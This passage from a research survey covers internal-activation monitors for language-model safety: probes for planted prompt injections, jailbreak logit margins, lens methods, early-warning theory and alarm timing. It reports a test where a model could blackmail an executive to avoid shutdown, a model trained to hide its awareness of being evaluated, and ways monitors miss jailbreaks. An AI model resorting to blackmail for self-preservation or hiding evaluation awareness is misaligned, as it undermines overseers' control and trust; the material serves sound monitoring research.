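Some of the best evidence for probes comes from agents that read emails, web pages and other outside material. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained a planted instruction. They tested eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The strictest test used task types, attacks and agent instructions that were all absent from training.

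AUROC on this test ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, while random directions averaged between 0.46 and 0.59. A probe trained on only one combination of task type, attack and agent instructions reached 0.944 on the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. The researchers used the test results to choose the best layer for each model, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. But a probe for Qwen3-8B reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks, and it transferred between English and Chinese.

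The probe detects exposure to a planted instruction, whether or not the agent obeys it. This is easier than predicting what the agent will do. Gao's monitor had to predict which agents would carry out an instruction they had already read, and it caught none of the 38 cases at its preset threshold. Dong and colleagues found that models could encode their exposure clearly and still follow the attacker's instruction.

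They therefore used the probe to decide when to intervene. If its score passed 0.5, the system inserted a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. On difficult tasks, the share of successful attacks fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B. Inserting the warning every time gave similar protection but interfered more with ordinary work. The larger model completed 92.4% of ordinary tasks with no intervention, 89.7% with the probe and 82.4% when the warning was always inserted. The probes also remained effective when attackers rewrote their instructions to fool the agent, though none of these attacks directly targeted the probe.

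An agent can also do damage without any planted instruction or openly harmful text. *Agent Safety From Within* compared harmful content with unsafe tool use, such as making a payment when the user had asked only for a review. It isolated unsafe tool use with pairs of runs that had identical messages and actions but different descriptions of the tool the agent called. The output scores of three safety classifiers ranked these pairs no better than chance. Projecting the same classifiers' internal activations onto a difference of means ranked the unsafe run higher in up to 94% of pairs.

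The directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use were nearly perpendicular through most layers of the two general-purpose models compared. Directions computed from separate halves of the data for the same risk had cosine similarities as high as 0.81 and 0.87, so noise doesn't explain why the directions for the two risks differ. A probe trained only on harmful content could miss much of the unsafe tool use.

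A probe trained on both risks can give weight to both directions, but an operator can't tell from its score which risk raised it. Such a probe on Qwen3-4B averaged a macro-F1 of 80.7 out of 100 across six agent benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for the best open safety classifier. Macro-F1 reflects both missed cases and false alarms. When the training data excluded the benchmark under test, the probe's average fell to 62.6, compared with 61.1 for the classifier, and a probe on Llama-3.1-8B averaged 58.3. Most of the Qwen3-4B probe's advantage therefore came from having seen examples from the same benchmarks.

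## What do the logit lens and output logits detect?

The logit margin needs no labelled examples because its weights come from the model's output layer. But someone still has to choose which words to compare, and that choice affects the readings about as much as labels affect a probe.

### The margin as a projection

The output layer has a vector u for every token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is u · n(h), where h is the hidden state after the last layer and n is the rescaling step. If we average the logits of the compliance words and subtract the average for the refusal words, we get

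S = m · n(h), where m = (mean compliance vector) − (mean refusal vector)

The margin is therefore the projection of the rescaled hidden state onto m. With the RMSNorm formula, this becomes

S = √d × (m · h) / ‖h‖

(The rescaling step also multiplies each entry by a learned weight, which we can absorb into m.)

In the three-number example, "Sure" had the vector (1, 1, 0) and "Sorry" had (0, 1, 2), so m = (1, 0, −2). The state (2, 1, 2) has length 3, which gives a margin of √3 × (−2)/3, or −1.15. Raising the second number from 1 to 10 doesn't change m · h, but it lengthens the state and moves the margin to −0.33. An irrelevant change can therefore make a refusal look weaker. But rescaling doesn't change the margin's sign, so it can't affect when the margin crosses zero.

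Park and colleagues use only the ten highest-scoring tokens on each list, so m changes whenever a different token enters the top ten. This makes their margin a projection onto a direction that varies during the response.

The margin also misses anything that affects only later tokens, like the difference between the belief states that Shai and colleagues studied.

### The margin during a jailbreak

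Park and colleagues tracked the margin through 720 responses to harmful requests. They used three kinds of jailbreak on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with 60 responses for each pairing of model and jailbreak. Llama Guard classified 285 of the responses as successful jailbreaks.

The main readout is the first-crossing time, the first response token at which refusal words lead. Failed jailbreaks tend to cross early, while successful ones cross late or never. The crossing time separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.784 (95% interval 0.750 to 0.816), against 0.748 (0.715 to 0.780) for a baseline that looks for refusal keywords. The two intervals overlap.

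Pooling the responses makes these results look better than they are. Success rates ranged from 5% to 80% across conditions, so a readout can score well just by telling the conditions apart. We calculated from the published counts that ranking each response by its condition's success rate, without reading the response, gives an AUROC of 0.80.

| Readout | All responses pooled | Average of the 12 conditions |
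|---|---|---|
| First-crossing time | 0.784 | 0.679 |
| Mean margin, first five tokens | 0.771 | 0.717 |
| Mean margin, whole response | 0.758 | 0.750 |
| Refusal keywords | 0.748 | 0.702 |
| Success rate of the condition | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Within conditions, the keyword baseline did slightly better than the crossing time. The mean margin over the whole response did best, but it can't be computed until the response ends. Results also varied widely. Under the GCG jailbreak, the crossing time was near chance (0.519) for Qwen and almost perfect (0.987) for Llama, though the jailbreak succeeded in only five of those Llama responses.

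A negative mean margin is more informative than a positive one. Only 22 of the 241 responses in which refusal words led on average (9%) were successful jailbreaks, compared with 263 of the 479 in which compliance words led (55%).

The labels are uncertain. When two of the researchers judged a sample of responses by hand, Llama Guard agreed with them on 102 of the 132 clear cases. The sample deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed, so the agreement rate is probably higher on ordinary responses.

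### What a negative margin means

Refusal words can lead even in answers to harmless requests, so a negative margin does not always mean the model is refusing. For harmless requests in the GCG format, the average margin was −0.53 on Llama, −0.52 on Mistral and −0.60 on Qwen.

Park and colleagues also tested a rule that stops a response if the margin has not fallen below zero within five tokens. The rule cut the jailbreak success rate from 39.6% to 13.1% and stopped none of the plain harmless queries. Refusal words must therefore have led at some point in the first five tokens of each of those harmless answers. The rule also stopped 46.0% of harmless requests written in the jailbreak formats, so the margin depends on a prompt's format as well as on harm.

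The word lists may be part of the reason. They contain 26 refusal phrases, such as "Sorry" and "I cannot", and 21 compliance phrases, such as "Sure" and "Step 1". The method splits these phrases into tokens and scores each token separately, so the digit "1" from "Step 1" counts as compliance wherever it appears.

Comparing the two lists is still much better than using either one alone. The average refusal and compliance scores rise and fall together from token to token, with a correlation of 0.979, and subtracting one from the other removes this shared movement. In one comparison, the margin between them had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.622 for refusal scores alone and 0.518 for compliance scores alone.

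### Harm in words outside the list

A model can give harmful instructions without using any of the listed words. Park and colleagues compared word frequencies in compliant and refusing responses to find which words are typical of successful jailbreaks. The words most typical of compliance included "phishing", "deepfake" and "scam", and almost none of them were on the original list.

A score that counted these new words in finished responses reached an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.674 for the original words. But the new words came from the same responses the score classified. When Park and colleagues took the words from one model or kind of jailbreak and tested them on another, the average AUROC was only about 0.65. A longer list of harmful words would therefore work best on the kinds of harm its designer had already seen.

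Computing the margin also requires more access than many commercial services give. Some return only the highest-scoring tokens, and at a typical limit of 20, 2% to 3% of the refusal tokens appear among them. A margin computed from those scores had almost no correlation with the true margin.

### Controls for confidence and length

Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over all tokens, so it needs no word list. On 60 Llama responses, its AUROC was 0.898, close to the margin's 0.932. Much of what the margin detected could therefore be the model's confidence, as with Carmichael's probes.

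The length of the logit vector had an AUROC of 0.441, which is near chance. This is some evidence against using overall size as a readout, although the length of the logit vector isn't the same as the norm of the hidden state. The 60 responses included few successful jailbreaks, so none of these three figures is precise.

### The margin, the projection and a probe on the same responses

Park and colleagues compared the margin with a refusal projection. For each model, they computed a difference of means at the middle layer and projected the hidden states during the response onto it. A higher margin means more compliance and a higher projection means more refusal, so the two should be negatively correlated.

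Over the first five steps, the correlation was negative, as expected, in 10 of the 12 conditions. It was strong only on Llama, where it ranged from −0.70 to −0.79. On Mistral and Gemma it ranged from −0.14 to −0.46, so the two readings shared at most about a fifth of their variation. On Qwen it was positive for two of the three jailbreaks, at 0.33 and 0.17. The pattern was similar at two other layers, so the choice of the middle layer doesn't explain the results.

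On Llama, the margin most often moved one token before the projection. This could be because the token the model picks from its logits becomes part of the input for its next hidden state. A one-token lead doesn't establish that the margin gives a useful warning, since one token is very little time.

The appendix also reports how well each readout separated successful from failed jailbreaks. Each figure below is a model's average across the three kinds of jailbreak, which avoids the problem with pooling.

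| Readout | Llama | Qwen | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, first five tokens | 0.883 | 0.574 | 0.634 | 0.683 | 0.694 |
| Projection, first five tokens | 0.861 | 0.588 | 0.770 | 0.793 | 0.753 |
| Probe, first five tokens | 0.855 | 0.730 | 0.796 | 0.829 | 0.803 |
| Margin, whole response | 0.943 | 0.551 | 0.684 | 0.796 | 0.744 |
| Projection, whole response | 0.874 | 0.728 | 0.905 | 0.797 | 0.826 |
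| Probe, whole response | 0.779 | 0.733 | 0.842 | 0.804 | 0.790 |

On average, the two readouts that use hidden states did better than the margin, but the margin did best on Llama. On Qwen, the margin was close to chance while the probe reached 0.73, so Qwen's hidden states contained information about the outcome that the listed words didn't reveal. With only 180 responses per model, differences of a few hundredths mean little.

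### Reading earlier layers

The margin so far uses only the last layer. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, reads a hidden state h from an earlier layer in the same way:

lens(h) = softmax(W n(h))

Here W is the table of all word vectors, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens works if the earlier layer represents a concept along the same direction as the last layer.

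Suppose instead that a model represents refusal along its first axis at layer 12, and later layers rotate it onto the second axis, which the output layer reads. A refusal of strength 10 is (10, 0) at layer 12 and (0, 10) at the final layer. The logit lens also reads the second axis, so at layer 12 it gives 0 even though the refusal is already at full strength.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, is biased toward certain tokens, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

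Those findings come from Belrose and colleagues, whose 2023 paper *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* proposed a remedy. The tuned lens trains a correction for each layer, so that the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W n(Ah + b))

where A is a matrix and b a vector. Belrose and colleagues also treated the sequence of predictions from layer to layer as a trajectory and used it to detect malicious inputs. That method uses whole distributions over the vocabulary, so its success doesn't show that a single margin would be enough.

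A lens trained to match the final output, such as the tuned lens, can miss information that matters for safety monitoring. If a model detects a planted instruction but doesn't follow it, the final output may contain no trace of the instruction, and the lens isn't trained to show that the model detected it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps and go straight to the output. They considered it less useful than the plain logit lens for studying a model's internal computation.

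### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose a lens based on cause and effect. For each layer, they calculate how a small change to the hidden state would change the last layer's hidden state, both at the same token and at later ones. This relationship is a matrix of slopes called a Jacobian. They average it over token positions and 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix J for the layer, and then compute

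Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W n(Jh))

If J leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. In the rotated refusal example, J would map (10, 0) to (0, 10), and the lens using J would read 10.

A margin computed with this lens is still a projection, apart from the rescaling:

m · (Jh) = (Jᵀm) · h

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The lens therefore replaces m with a different direction at each layer. In the same way, every token in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use single directions of this kind to test whether a concept is present above a threshold, which is a one-dimensional readout.

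Averaging the Jacobian is a simplification, because the real Jacobian depends on the context. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) examines when the average works well. If activations were normally distributed, the average slope would equal the slope of the best linear fit, by Stein's lemma. Real activations aren't normally distributed, which introduces errors. *REVEAL* (2026) adds that the effect of the final rescaling also depends on the context, so averaging effects on the last hidden state isn't the same as averaging effects on the word scores.

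### What the Jacobian lens can and can't read

Output logits can miss a concept that the lens detects at earlier layers. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens's top word was "orange" at a range of layers, then changed to the rest of "crookedly" in the last few. A monitor that read only the output would have found no sign of the fruit.

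The lens also detected safety-relevant content. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, the lens's top words included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", although the model's reply never mentioned the results. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Before the model had written anything, the lens gave words such as "leverage" and "threat", as well as "fake" and "fictional".

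Gurnee and colleagues then erased the directions for words such as "fake" and "simulation" from the model's middle layers. The share of responses that openly called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180, so these directions affect behaviour. To judge their accuracy as an alarm, we would need to know how often the same words appear in ordinary conversations. The researchers had also picked the words from readouts on these same six prompts.

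A model can use information that the lens doesn't reveal. When asked to continue a passage set in the past, the model correctly used the past tense, but "past" never appeared among the lens's top words. It did appear when the model was asked when the events took place. Gurnee and colleagues caution that a well-practised harmful behaviour might likewise occur without appearing in the lens.

This fits with how little of the hidden state the lens captures. A combination of up to about 25 token directions accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations, but this part disproportionately influences what the model reports. When researchers swapped one concept for another using only this part of each concept's vector, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped only the remaining part, which contained about 93% of the variation, it did so in 5%.

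The lens also works mainly with single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to express. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it is most informative in the middle of the network, from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the layers in Sonnet 4.5.

### The two lenses on the same hidden states

*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared the Jacobian lens with the plain logit lens on pairs of models that behaved almost identically. Both models in a pair started from the same Qwen1.5 model. One received safety training, and the other received the same safety training after first being trained on 1,000 harmful examples. Afterwards, both complied with fewer than 1% of harmful requests on average.

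The hidden difference appeared when the researchers trained both copies on 200 more harmful examples. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose to 32.9% for the copy with only safety training and to 44.8% for the other.

Yang and colleagues looked for this difference before the extra training. They took the lens's top 20 words at four points in each response and had another language model count those that named a harmful goal or a means to it. They averaged the counts over 800 prompts and over layers between 45% and 90% of the depth. The table gives the average count for the copy with earlier harmful training minus that for the other copy. Each number in brackets is the difference divided by half the width of its 95% interval, so a value above 1 means the interval excludes zero.

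| Lens | 0.5B model | 4B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | −0.006 (−0.5) | +0.052 (1.5) | +0.035 (1.7) |
| Jacobian lens fitted to each copy | +0.111 (2.8) | +0.121 (1.6) | +0.100 (1.5) |
| Jacobian lens fitted to the original model | +0.136 (3.4) | +0.302 (4.4) | +0.242 (3.6) |

The Jacobian lens gave a larger difference than the logit lens at every model size, and only the Jacobian lens detected the difference in the smallest model. But in the two larger models, the logit lens's differences were about as large relative to their uncertainty as those from the lens fitted to each copy. A lens that finds more harmful words in both copies can produce a larger difference without separating the copies more reliably.

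The lens fitted to the original model did best, possibly because using the same lens for both copies removes differences between separately fitted lenses. Reusing one lens also saves computing time, since each fit took about seven hours on one graphics processor.

These results come from one training run per model size, and a difference of 0.1 means about one extra harmful word in ten lists of 20. That may be enough to compare two models over 800 prompts, but it is far too small for judging a single response. The readout also counts harmful concepts even when the answer is safe. A model has to recognize a harmful request in order to refuse it, so a monitor that flagged every response where such words appeared would flag many proper refusals.

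### The Jacobian lens against trained probes

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested whether readouts can detect when a model recognises that it is being evaluated without saying so. To label each response, they trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in fewer than 1% of responses when the prompt said that the conversation was not an evaluation.

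They then tried to predict the symbol from activations recorded before the model began to reason. One readout, similar to a logit margin, was the lens's score for evaluation words minus its score for deployment words, averaged over the middle and later layers. They built this lens and ten linear probes on the original model, which had not learned the symbol's meaning.

| AUROC on each set of prompts | Lens, extended word lists | Lens, alternative word list | Best probe |
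|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 |
| BBH | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.661 |

The lens with the extended lists had a slightly higher median than the best probe, but the probe did better on two of the four sets. Both medians are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of 22 lens readouts and the best of ten probes. The BBH results are hard to interpret because the first word of the prompt alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

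The choice of words mattered more than the choice between lens and probe. With the alternative word list, the same lens's median performance on the same hidden states was barely above chance. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable, even though their model mostly reacted to obvious cues such as the format of a test question.

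## Can a readout warn before a failure begins?

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach an abrupt change. A ball in a bowl takes longer to roll back after a knock if the bowl is shallow, and if the bowl keeps flattening, the ball eventually rolls out. Researchers call this slower recovery critical slowing down and use it to forecast changes in climate, ecosystems and the brain. A monitor could in principle use it to warn of a failure without any examples of that failure, but only if its readout registers the part of the system that is slowing down.

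### Two modes and three readouts

Suppose a hidden state has two modes, which are directions at right angles that fluctuate independently. Each follows the rule

next x = a × x + noise

where the noise has variance 1 and a is the mode's persistence. At a persistence of 0.9, 35% of a disturbance remains after ten steps. At 0.99, 90% remains. The variance V of a mode must satisfy V = a²V + 1, so

V = 1 / (1 − a²)

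and the correlation between successive values, called the autocorrelation, is a. The slow mode's persistence rises from 0.9 to 0.99 as the transition approaches, while the fast mode's stays at 0.5. The table gives the variance of three projections.

| Persistence of the slow mode | Aligned with the slow mode | Cosine of 0.1 with it | At right angles to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 1.37 | 1.33 |
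| 0.95 | 10.3 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 1.82 | 1.33 |

The projection with a cosine of 0.1 gives 1% weight to the slow mode's variance and 99% to the fast mode's. When the persistence reaches 0.95, the aligned projection's variance has nearly doubled, but this projection's variance has risen by only 0.05. With 500 readings, chance typically shifts the estimated variance by about 0.11, so a monitor would probably miss the rise until much closer to the transition.

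A random direction does even worse. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with the slow mode is typically about 1/64. If all the other modes behave like the fast one, the variance along the random direction rises by less than 1% even when the slow mode's persistence reaches 0.99. The norm has the same problem, because the average squared norm is the sum of the variances of all 4,096 modes and would rise by only 0.8%.

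Recording the change from one token to the next doesn't help either. For the slow mode alone, the variance of that change is 2/(1 + a), which falls slightly, from 1.05 to 1.01.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026) analyse the general case in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, using a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable state disappears as a parameter λ approaches its critical value of 0. The variance along the critical direction grows in proportion to 1/√|λ|, while the variance in other directions stays constant. Any readout that isn't exactly at right angles to the critical direction therefore eventually shows rising variance as a warning, but the constant variance from other directions can hide the rise until very late.

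Variance from other directions can also make the transition look further away than it is. Suppose the critical direction initially contributes 1 to the readout's variance and the other directions contribute 9. When only 1% of the original distance to the transition remains, the critical direction's contribution has grown to 10, and the total has risen from 10 to 19. A monitor that attributed all the variance to the critical direction would estimate that (10/19)², or 28%, of the distance remains.

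The second model, a damped oscillator, also shows that rates of change can be poor readouts. Near the transition, the variance of its position grows without limit, but the variance of its velocity stays the same.

### Finding the slow direction

If we can record the whole hidden state over time, we can look for the slow direction in the data. *Finding the direction of lowest resilience in multivariate complex systems* (Weinans, Lever and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of doing this. Principal component analysis finds the direction with the highest variance. Min/max autocorrelation factors first rescales the data to have the same variance in every direction, then finds the direction in which successive points differ least.

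The rescaling matters when some directions are noisier than others. If the fast mode in the example had noise three times as large, its variance would be 12, compared with 5.3 for the slow mode. Principal component analysis would then select the fast mode, while the autocorrelation method would still select the slow one.

Weinans and colleagues tested both methods on simulations of a species living in three patches, vegetation in the Sahara, and a network of five genes. They disturbed each system in 1,000 random directions to see which disturbance lasted longest. The autocorrelation method found the direction of slowest recovery in the first two systems but not in the gene network, where some disturbances grow before they fade. Both methods became unreliable when the noise was very uneven, and the autocorrelation method needed closely spaced readings.

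Too little data could be a serious obstacle for language models. The estimates settled after about 60,000 time points for the first two systems and 20,000 for the genes, although none of these systems had more than five variables. A 500-token response gives 500 points in 4,096 dimensions. A designer could combine many responses, but this assumes that the slow direction is the same in all of them.

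### Transitions that give no such warning

Critical slowing down occurs when a stable state gradually loses its stability. *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) describes two other kinds of transition that can happen without it. In noise-induced tipping, a large random disturbance knocks the system out of a state that is still stable. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change too quickly for the system to keep up.

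A jailbreak in a single message probably resembles a sudden push out of a stable state more than a gradual loss of stability. Slow drift over a conversation is more likely to show critical slowing down, but a monitor that takes one reading per reply has only 15 readings after 15 turns, far too few to estimate a change in variance.

A readout can also give a false alarm. The review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) points out that variance and autocorrelation can both rise in a purely linear system, with no transition ahead, if the noise is correlated over time and its properties change. Changes in the text could easily have this effect on a readout, for example when a conversation moves from short factual questions to a long story.

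More flexible methods can outperform these two statistics. Sevinchan and colleagues trained a network on about a million simulated examples, and it detected transitions earlier and more accurately across 14 systems from climate science, engineering and biology. Some of the test examples involved rate-induced tipping, which the training simulations did not contain.

### A seizure warning from one signal

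A readout can also be least informative about its target just before the transition. Montanari and colleagues found this in the Epileptor, a five-variable model of epileptic seizures. One slow variable determines how close the model is to a seizure, so it is the natural target for a warning. The readout is the sum of two other variables and resembles an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity.

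The estimate of the slow variable is sensitive to small errors in the readout and its rates of change. The calculated sensitivity was below 100 during seizures and about 10,000 in the normal state. It exceeded 10 million at two points there, one of them exactly where the model switches to a seizure, so functional observability fails where a warning matters most. Measuring the two variables separately instead of adding them kept the sensitivity low throughout.

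Montanari and colleagues then used this weakness as a signal. They stacked five successive readings into each delay vector and computed the smallest singular value of the delay vectors in a short moving window. This value is near zero when the vectors lie close to a lower-dimensional subspace, as they do when the readout carries little information about the state. In the model, the value was low in the normal state and rose sharply near the switch to a seizure.

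In EEG recordings from patients, the value often fell before a seizure and then rose sharply near its start. The pattern appeared in every patient in the dataset, but Montanari and colleagues left a thorough statistical test to future work. To use the pattern as an alarm, a doctor would need to know how often it occurs without a seizure.

### A dot product that marks the switch

In a simplified language model, one projection can mark a transition exactly. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, study a model that keeps only the attention step and chooses between a desirable output B and an undesirable output D. Each output has a vector, and if r is the model's current state, the readout is

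x = r · (D − B)

This is a logit margin without the rescaling step, so the model produces B when x is negative and D when x is positive.

The simplest version has one layer, and r is a weighted average of the vectors for the prompt and all outputs so far. Suppose the prompt alone gives x = −3.5, each B in the text has a value of +1, and attention weights them all equally. After n outputs of B,

x = (−3.5 + n) / (1 + n)

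The readings are −3.5, −1.25, −0.5, −0.125 and then +0.1, so the model produces B four times before switching to D. A monitor could use the readout's steady rise toward zero as a warning, but not the crossing itself, which happens at the same step as the switch.

Real models have many layers, and their MLPs and normalisation steps can change when the switch occurs. Huo and Johnson tested the idea on seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. For D − B, they used the difference between the average activations for groups of desirable and undesirable phrases. The sign of the projection correctly predicted whether the undesirable output would come immediately or later in 19 of 21 cases. They also report that one outcome was more common than the other, so always guessing that outcome might have done well too. A prediction of "later" also doesn't specify when the undesirable output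 will come.

### Summarising a series of readings

Most monitors summarise a series of probe readings without using a theory of transitions. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) used probes on seven reasoning models to predict whether the final answer would be harmful from only the prompt and the reasoning before it. A text monitor can fail at this task because the written reasoning and the answer differed in safety in 3% to 12% of cases.

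Probes that read a single token had an average AUROC of 72.0%. Average-pooling, which takes the mean of the activations over all tokens so far, reached 91.3%. Max-pooling, which keeps the highest value so far, reached 92.5%. The single-token scores were also erratic, changing by an average of 0.26 between neighbouring tokens on a scale from 0 to 1.

The size of the gap depends on the training data. We averaged the published results over the seven models for each kind of training data.

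| Training data | Single token | Max-pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled texts inside a question about harm | 70.5% | 92.1% |
| Responses only, inside the same question | 53.3% | 87.8% |
| Labelled texts as ordinary messages | 78.7% | 94.0% |
| The model's own reasoning, labelled by its answer | 85.5% | 96.0% |

The single-token probes did much better when their training examples matched the task, narrowing the gap to about 10 points. Pooling still helped in all 28 combinations of model and training data.

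In this pooling, the probe turns each hidden state into a vector, keeps the highest value so far in every entry, and only then computes a score. Like Doda's trajectory model, it produces one number from many remembered values, so the experiment doesn't show how well a history of single scores would do. Taking the highest refusal score so far instead would hide a fading refusal, because that maximum can never fall, whereas the score of Chrabąszcz and colleagues can move in either direction.

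In a second step, a trajectory classifier was trained on statistics from the series of pooled scores, such as the average, the trend, the largest drop and the final value. The static probe, which uses a single pooled score, had an AUROC below 70% in 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. The trajectory classifier improved on it in all 34, by an average of 21.7 points, but added little where the static probe was already strong.

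Part of this gain may come from adding a second trained classifier. On the Aegis dataset, for example, the static probe for one Gemma model had an AUROC of 30.7%, so it usually ranked harmless cases above harmful ones. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 69.3%, and a classifier trained on Aegis can learn to do that. That classifier reached 93.3%, so the series must have contained more information than the reversed scores. A classifier trained on a different dataset still reached 80.2%.

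The trajectory classifier's advantage is less clear when the written reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful. In these cases, the classifier and the static probe each caught roughly 40% of harmful answers at a false-positive rate of 5%. The classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but the groups were too small for the difference to be significant.

Predictions of harm improved gradually as the monitor read more of the reasoning. The most useful statistics described where the score ended up, such as its final value. For mathematical errors, the first 5% of the reasoning was nearly as informative as all of it, and fluctuations in the score mattered most. An early alarm for harm would therefore be less accurate than a later one.

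### Scoring alarms against the onset

None of these AUROCs shows whether an alarm would come in time. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, propose a protocol called PREWARN that measures the timing directly. It needs responses in which someone has marked the onset of the failure, and it has three steps:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate and set the alarm threshold on validation data to meet it.
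2. Run the monitor on new responses without changing the threshold.
3. Compare the first alarm in each failing response with the onset.

They applied it to a failure in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. The start of the repetition is fairly easy to mark, though repetition isn't harmful in the way that instructions for a weapon are. Three models each wrote ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and reviewers checked every test response that had reached the limit.

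The main monitor is a linear probe on one layer. De Negri and colleagues trained it to give high scores starting 256 tokens before a loop began, so it had to learn signs of the loop that were not yet visible in the text. They set the threshold so that at most 5% of healthy validation responses raised an alarm at any point, which accounts for the extra false alarms that come from repeated readings.

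| | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Failing responses that raised an alarm | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| First alarm before the onset | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| The same for random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Median first alarm | 172 tokens before | 137 tokens before | 108 tokens after |
| False alarms | 5.6% | 5.4% | 5.2% |

The AUROC is nearly perfect for all three models, but the probe usually warns before a loop begins on only two of them. On Mistral, it detected loops but gave little or no advance warning, flagging tokens just before the onset no more often than earlier ones.

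A high AUROC is weak evidence here that a readout can warn before a loop begins. Consider a rule that has no access to activations and flags only the last token of any response that reaches the length limit. Its AUROC is about 0.999 on all three models, because every looping response reaches that limit and few healthy ones do. Yet the rule can never warn, because it flags a loop only after the loop has used up all the remaining tokens.

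AUROC is also a poor guide for choosing a probe. On Apertus, it stayed above 0.96 at every layer, but the share of the last 256 tokens before the onset that the probe flagged was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst. De Negri and colleagues ranked 27 ways of training the probe by AUROC on validation data, and this ranking agreed only weakly with the share of those tokens flagged on test data (a rank correlation of 0.33). Ranking by the share flagged on validation data predicted the test results far better (0.94).

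A hospital system for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had the same problem. De Negri and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation in which its AUROC was 0.87 over all predictions, 0.62 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 before doctors began acting on a suspicion of it. Some of the system's apparent skill probably came from data that reflected the doctors' suspicions.

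### Activations, text and confidence

De Negri and colleagues also compared the probe with monitors that read only the output. Some measured how much the text had already repeated itself, and others measured the model's confidence, which is high for each token once the model is in a loop. None warned much more often than random alarms. The confidence monitors did worse than random, and on Apertus their first alarm came before the onset in only 11% to 13% of looping responses. They reacted to the repetition after it had started. The output therefore contained little warning of this failure that a simple formula could use, while the hidden states of two models contained a good deal.

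Some of the probe's success may come from response length. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually begin later than healthy responses end, so a probe that tracked only token position would have an advantage. The longer a healthy response ran, the more tokens the probes flagged.

Retraining the layers below the probe made it flag more than twice as much of the warning window. But many of the new flags came long before the onset, and the share of responses with a first alarm in time barely rose, from 66% to 70% on Apertus at the same layer. At the best layer, the median first alarm on Apertus came 232 tokens before the onset. This version also needs a second run through the retrained layers, because the model that writes the text must stay unchanged.

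The warnings were less reliable on new kinds of prompts. On programming and medical questions, which were absent from training, the original probe's first alarm came before the loop began in only 20% of looping responses on Llama and 12% on Mistral. Its false-alarm rate was below 1%, well under the 5% limit, so the threshold was stricter than necessary for these prompts. A lower threshold might have given early warning of more loops, but a designer would need examples of healthy responses to the new prompts to set it.

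The measured lead also depends on where reviewers place the onset. De Negri and colleagues put it at the first appearance of the pattern, before a reader could know that the pattern would repeat. Placing the onset at the first repetition would increase the measured lead of every alarm.

When failures are rare, even a probe with a good warning rate can raise mostly false alarms. About 32 of every 1,000 test responses from Apertus fell into a loop. The probe would flag all 32, about 21 of them in time, but it would also flag about 54 healthy responses. Stopping every flagged response would therefore interrupt more healthy responses than failing ones. A milder intervention, such as regenerating the next few sentences, could still be worthwhile.

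### Harmful dialogue

The evidence of early warning is weaker for harmful responses. *ForeSight* (2026) predicts whether a response will be harmful using selected entries of the hidden states from several layers at the first generated token. At that point the model has generated almost no harmful content, but a single reading at the start can't track a refusal that weakens later.

*AERIC* (2026) takes a reading at every token and is designed for dialogue in which the harm is implicit, such as advice that sounds supportive but encourages self-harm. Its score combines three linear readouts:

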